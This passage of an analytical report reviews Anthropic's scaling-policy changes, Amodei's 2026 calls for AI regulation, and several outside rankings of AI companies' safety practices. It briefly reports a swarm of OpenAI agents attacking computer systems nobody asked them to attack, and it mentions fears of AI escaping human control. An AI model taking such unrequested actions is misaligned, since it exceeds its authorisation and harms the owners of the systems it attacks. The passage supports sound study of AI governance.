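- **Unclear tests.** Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models appear before they end.
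- **Little government action.** Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, and this mostly did not happen.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND considers its highest standard for protecting weights "currently not possible", and expects it to require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic also said that parts of the old policy had worked. The policy had pushed the company to build the classifiers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

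Williams and Freund accept the collective action problem but identify drawbacks to the change. The old promise made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and an actual pause would have sent governments a strong signal. Many people had taken the promise as binding, Anthropic had not corrected them, and some now trust the company less. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

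They nevertheless came to see the new version more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and under the old rules the company had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. But it still sets the goals and judges its own progress, and outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances.

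Anthropic has since made small fixes to the policy. In April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it, and later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, keeps the argument against pausing unilaterally.

### From a prototype to a call for law

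Williams and Freund also argued that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. Amodei pushed harder for it three months after their analysis.

Amodei did not call for binding rules immediately after Bletchley. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he explained that Anthropic had concluded in 2023 and 2024 that detailed legislation was premature, because nobody knew what form the risks would take. He had learned from the RSP that a fixed list of requirements can omit the biggest risks, and that requirements that hardly matter may take up 95% of the effort. So the company supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results.

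By June 2026 he thought this was no longer enough, citing the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. He proposed rules modelled on American aviation safety. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or deter the release of a model that failed. This is close to the testing and auditing regime he had described at Bletchley, except that an authority other than the developer would make the final decision.

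In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he went further and called for slower progress. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, that progress had sped up drastically since the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because studying that year's models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This view is slightly at odds with the promise he had presented at Bletchley, although that promise concerned future models rather than the ones he had then.

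The November essay lists five principles for an American law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. Amodei wants states to be able to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and want to act on AI, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, suggests the White House may be unreceptive.

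Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He attributed the delay to a decision to require better alignment and security than the company then had, in a passage quoted in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into stronger ones, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

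The delay resembles what Amodei promised in 2023, since Anthropic held back a stronger model until its safeguards improved. It did so alone and in a close race, although Version 3.0 does not require it to in those circumstances. But under the 2023 plan, a test result would trigger the pause, and the safeguards needed to end it would be public. When Amodei announced the delay, he named neither a test result nor a specific safeguard that would allow training to begin, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company will have met its own standard when it starts training in January.

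## How outside reviewers compared Anthropic with other companies

The UK government published the companies' policies to make their practices more transparent and to spread the good ones. It did not rank the companies, but others soon did. On 31 October 2023, the day before the summit opened, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a research centre at Cambridge, published scores for six companies, and Anthropic's was the highest.

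### The CFI scores

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, checked each company's policy against the 42 practices in the government's guidance. A group of 15 researchers gave a company 2 points if it met a practice, 1 if it might meet it and 0 if it did not, so a perfect score was 84 points. At least two people independently assigned and checked each score. Multiplying the published percentages by 84 gives the approximate points:

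| Company | Score | Points | Grade | Did well on | Lost most points on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B | Responsible capability scaling | Data input controls |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C | Most areas | Scaling: no policy published yet |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C | Security | Scaling: relied on OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C | Safety research | Scaling: no policy published yet |
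| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E | Physical security of data centres | Model reporting: no mention of model cards |
| Meta | 48% | 40 | F | Research on risks | Securing model weights, preventing misuse |

Anthropic led by about six points, equal to fully meeting three practices. It was the only one of the six companies with a published scaling policy at the time. Scaling accounts for seven of the 42 practices, or 14 points, and Anthropic's three closest rivals all lost most of their points there. Its lead may therefore reflect little more than having finished its policy first. Anthropic no longer has that advantage, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists published scaling policies from all six companies.

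Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues wrote that no company was meeting more than 82% of the practices, but their percentages include partial credit for practices possibly met. Anthropic could have reached 69 points with 34 practices met, one possibly met and seven failed, or with 27 met and 15 possibly met. In the second case, it clearly met only 64%.

Anthropic did worst on data, where the reviewers thought it had misread the question. That area has four practices worth 8 points in total, and Anthropic lost about 15 points overall, so it lost at least 7 in other areas. The reviewers wanted it to share more information with outside auditors and governments. They also had a minor complaint that it had spread its answers over several web pages.

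None of the six companies had invited outsiders to assess its training data, and none met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, for instance by being able to withdraw a model quickly. All six met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers took as a sign that the government had worded it too loosely.

Meta's last place partly reflects a dispute about open models. A company that lets anyone download its model weights can't keep them secret and has few ways to monitor how people use them, so it will score badly on both security and misuse. Whether that makes its policy worse overall depends on how much the reader values open release.

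### Why Soares would fail every company

MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* contains two more rankings, by Nate Soares and Matthew Gray. Soares ranked Anthropic just ahead of OpenAI in first place, mainly because Anthropic seemed to take the possibility of ASL-4 models more seriously. Gray, who had read the policies more closely, rated the two about equal. He thought a proper comparison would have to wait for OpenAI's scaling policy.

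Both men ranked Google DeepMind third, Microsoft fourth, Amazon fifth and Meta last. They agreed with CFI about Meta and broadly about Anthropic, but ranked OpenAI first or second, while CFI ranked it fourth.

Gray was less impressed by Anthropic's security. He called the company "aspirational" because it could cite only its own calls for better security at AI labs, while older technology companies could cite decades of experience. He doubted that Anthropic's or OpenAI's security was as good as Amazon's, though he did not know how well Amazon protected its AI work.

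Soares thought none of the policies was close to adequate and would have given every company an F, although "some get a much higher F grade than others". Anthropic's B from CFI is compatible with this because CFI measured how well a policy fitted the government's guidance, while Soares judged whether developing AI under that policy would be acceptably safe.

Soares thinks companies should not be building stronger models at all, whereas the guidance describes how to build them carefully. In his view, any technical work that brings smarter-than-human AI closer carries an unacceptable risk, and today's methods will not scale safely to superintelligence. He wants an indefinite pause. Failing that, he would prefer developers to promise not to scale unless they really need to, and to say in advance what would count as a need. Anthropic's policy instead allowed scaling by default, but Soares still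 welcomed its conditions for pausing as a first step.

A company could therefore score 84 out of 84 with CFI and still get an F from Soares. His F depends on his view of the danger, and a reader who thinks the risk is much lower has no particular reason to accept the grade. His ranking of the companies depends less on that view. However, Anthropic's 82% is not very reassuring to a reader who shares his view.

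### A closer look at the scaling policy

CFI singled out Anthropic for praise in one area, scaling. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) examined this area more closely in *Responsible Scaling*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation. They compared only Anthropic's policy with the guidance and gave no scores.

The government had divided its advice on scaling into 27 detailed recommendations. Four IAPS researchers each chose six they considered essential, meaning that a scaling policy without them would fail to reduce catastrophic risk significantly. They kept the eight recommendations that at least two of the four had chosen, then combined two on risk thresholds to make seven.

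The reviewers called the RSP a "commendable first step" and wanted other companies to copy several parts of it, including the plan for a pause and the affirmative case for safety at ASL-4. They also approved of how Anthropic combined tests of a model's existing abilities with forecasts of what later models might do.

The reviewers mainly criticized the thresholds as too vague for different experts to agree on whether a model had crossed them. For example, Anthropic's trigger for ASL-3 included a "substantial" increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse.

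IAPS used biological weapons to illustrate the problem. Anthropic's tentative ASL-4 threshold for misuse was that AI had become the "primary source of risk" in a major area. IAPS took this to mean that the risk from AI would have to equal the risk from all other sources combined. It cited a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie that, without AI, the chance of a bioweapons disaster killing more than 1,000 people is above 1% a year. On that reading, AI could add a risk of about 1% a year before a model counted as ASL-4.

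Other industries tolerate much less risk. For events that kill 1,000 people or more, the maximum tolerances that IAPS cites range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. The British Health and Safety Executive set the higher figure in 1991 and later made it ten times stricter. The Czech Republic uses the lower figure for hazardous facilities.

Even the most lenient of these tolerances is 100 times lower than the level implied by Anthropic's threshold. Over a century, an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about a 1% chance of at least one disaster, while an annual risk of 1 in 100 adds up to about 63%. IAPS tentatively suggested starting ASL-4 within the range of maximum tolerances, and ASL-3 at a risk 100 times lower.

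The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic because the threshold concerns the risk before safeguards, while industrial tolerances normally describe the risk that remains when a plant's safety systems are working. A model just below ASL-4 would already have the ASL-3 safeguards, so Anthropic was not proposing to accept a 1 in 100 chance of disaster every year. The example does show how dangerous a model could become before the strictest safeguards applied.

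IAPS also objected to tying the threshold to the risk from other sources, whatever the exact figures, because the threshold would move whenever that risk did. If advances in biotechnology raised the non-AI risk to 10% a year, the risk from AI would also have to reach 10% before ASL-4 applied. If better biosecurity lowered the non-AI risk, a model could become ASL-4 without being any more dangerous. A less scrupulous company could also choose whichever estimate of the non-AI risk suited it. IAPS therefore recommended fixed limits, ideally set by a government or industry body.

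The tests might also miss some of a model's abilities. IAPS cited research in which offering a language model a $300,000 tip for a better answer improved its performance. If such a small change to a prompt can improve performance, a low test score is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

The RSP had two further gaps involving governments. Anthropic mentioned consulting them only about loosening its own restrictions in an extreme emergency, and it did not promise to tell a government when one of its models had crossed a threshold. IAPS wanted it to do so at ASL-3 or ASL-4.

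Anthropic also planned outside audits only from ASL-4. IAPS wanted outsiders to check Anthropic's testing methods and individual results by ASL-3 at the latest, since the risk of catastrophic misuse would already be substantially higher by then. It pointed to aviation, where manufacturers inspect their suppliers and government authorities inspect the manufacturers.

The government had asked companies to alert the authorities and to let outsiders verify that they were following their policies. Both requests come under scaling, the area where CFI thought Anthropic did particularly well. IAPS probably found more gaps because it examined one policy in detail, while CFI's reviewers scored six companies on broad practices.

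### How far to trust the 2023 scores

These reviews mostly graded what companies wrote. Soares himself argued that written answers matter less than "actual behavior on the ground", and proposed that independent actuaries estimate the risk from each company. Gray added that such answers offer little to evaluate unless a company disputes the questions or says something plainly foolish. If one company offers up to $15,000 for reports of flaws and another offers $20,000, the difference is weak evidence of which is safer.

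Testing what companies do can produce quite a different ranking. *How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting* gives the results of an exercise that included sending companies test reports to see whether their reporting processes worked. Anthropic scored 13 out of 20, one point more than OpenAI and one less than Meta, which had come last in CFI's ranking. Google DeepMind and Microsoft each scored 18. A company could have earned 17 points just by listing a contact email address and responding to queries. The exercise covered only one of the nine areas, but Anthropic's written answer in that area had been thin.

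Anthropic may have lost some points on questions it had not seen in their final form when it wrote its letter. CFI published its scores only four days after the guidance and the policies came out. It called its work a "rapid review", invited criticism and shared its scoring spreadsheet so that readers could try different scores.

Many of those scores were matters of judgement. Soares, for example, first ranked Microsoft above Google DeepMind. He reversed the order after Gray pointed out that DeepMind had explicitly discussed bioweapons, while Microsoft had not mentioned catastrophic risks. CFI gave the two companies the same score.

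Two scorers in a later study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), independently made 480 yes-or-no judgements and initially agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. If CFI's reviewers had disagreed as often, they would have differed on about ten of the 42 practices for each company. Some of those disagreements would cancel out, but Anthropic's lead of only about six points is still weak evidence of a real difference. Scorer disagreement is much less likely to explain the gap of about 29 points between Anthropic and Meta.

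At least one reviewer had a professional tie to Anthropic. Jeffrey Ladish, a co-author of the CFI review, had helped build the company's information security programme through his consulting firm, according to his website. Filan (2024), in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, described this as past work in April 2024, but it is unclear whether it had ended by October 2023. The CFI article does not mention the connection.

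There is no evidence that this tie raised Anthropic's score. The tie involved one of 15 scorers, at least two people checked every score, and Soares and Gray also placed Anthropic at or near the top. Still, CFI should have disclosed the tie. The article names only nine of the scorers, so readers cannot check whether the other six had ties to any of the companies.

### Where later comparisons place Anthropic

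Wang and colleagues studied the promises companies made to the White House. They turned eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on information the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI ranked first with 25 indicators met, and Anthropic ranked second with 24.

The newest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded them in six areas. Anthropic came first again:

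| Company | White House commitments, 2024 evidence | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (A = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 2.28 |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 76.7% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 66.7% | Not graded |
| Meta | 66.7% | 1.32 |

In the White House study, companies got no credit for work they kept secret. This matters most for the security of model weights, where the 16 companies averaged only 17%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft scored highest, meeting two of the three indicators each, and only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme against insider threats. Anthropic and OpenAI were also the only companies to get credit for sharing information with the government, because they had agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

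Anthropic received all four points for marking AI-generated audio and images, although Claude produced neither. Its three closest rivals also received all four, so removing these points would not change the order of the four companies.

The 2026 index covers more of what companies do, including safety incidents, military work and whistleblowing. Anthropic led in five of the six areas. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment, because it tested for a broader range of dangers and worked with more outside testers. But Anthropic's overall grade was only a C+. Its grades ranged from a B+ for sharing information to a D+ for "existential safety", meaning its preparations for extreme risks from future AI. No company got higher than a D+ in that area.

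The panel gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, the highest grade in that area, but one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change and replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones, much as IAPS had suggested two years earlier. A reviewer also found "no independent audit and minimal external footprint" in Anthropic's risk assessment. The panel also criticised the company's military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians.

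Like the 2023 reviews, the index relies heavily on what companies disclose. The institute acknowledged that it could not verify their claims or assess how much they spend on protecting model weights. Five of the nine companies, including Anthropic, answered its survey, and doing so was itself one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator was whether a company had endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, which measures a political position more than a safety practice.

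The institute chose its panel for expertise and the absence of conflicts of interest, but it kept individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the experts disagreed. The index also overlaps slightly with the CFI review, because the institute took its evidence on safety research from a tracker by Zach Stein-Perlman, who co-wrote that review.

Soares's complaint that the best company may still be unsafe has found wider support. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), published on 18 November ahead of Anthropic's planned stock market listing, announced that the non-profit had joined a coalition disputing the company's reputation for safety. The signatories object that Anthropic is racing to be first to build AI that can improve itself, while warning that such AI could escape human control. They do not rank Anthropic against its rivals, and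 a higher ranking would not answer their objection.
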